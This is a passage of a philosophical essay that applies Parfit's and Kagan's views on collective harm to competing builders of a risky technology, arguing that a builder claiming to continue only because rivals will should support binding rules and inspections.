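Being replaceable is a better excuse if stopping alone would hand the lead to someone more careless. In that case, any builder that stops alone makes things worse, although the builders could reach a better outcome together. Each builder's right choice depends on what it has reason to expect the others to do. If each has good evidence that the rest will build, Parfit's view implies that each is right to build and that nobody deserves blame, even though together they act wrongly.

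Many people will find that hard to accept, and may prefer to hold each builder responsible for a fifth of the harm. Kagan explains why a consequentialist can't divide the harm this way. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth rescuer seems justified in staying, even when leaving would save one other person.

Parfit's result is less troubling given how much it depends on the builders being unable to coordinate. Two strangers who can't communicate may have no way to reach the better outcome, but five companies can talk to one another, let in inspectors and ask governments for a rule that binds them all, although antitrust law complicates any private deal. A builder that says it continues only because the others will has accepted that all of them should stop, so it has good reason to support such a rule. If it lobbies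 against one, it is helping to keep its rivals building and can no longer use them as its excuse.
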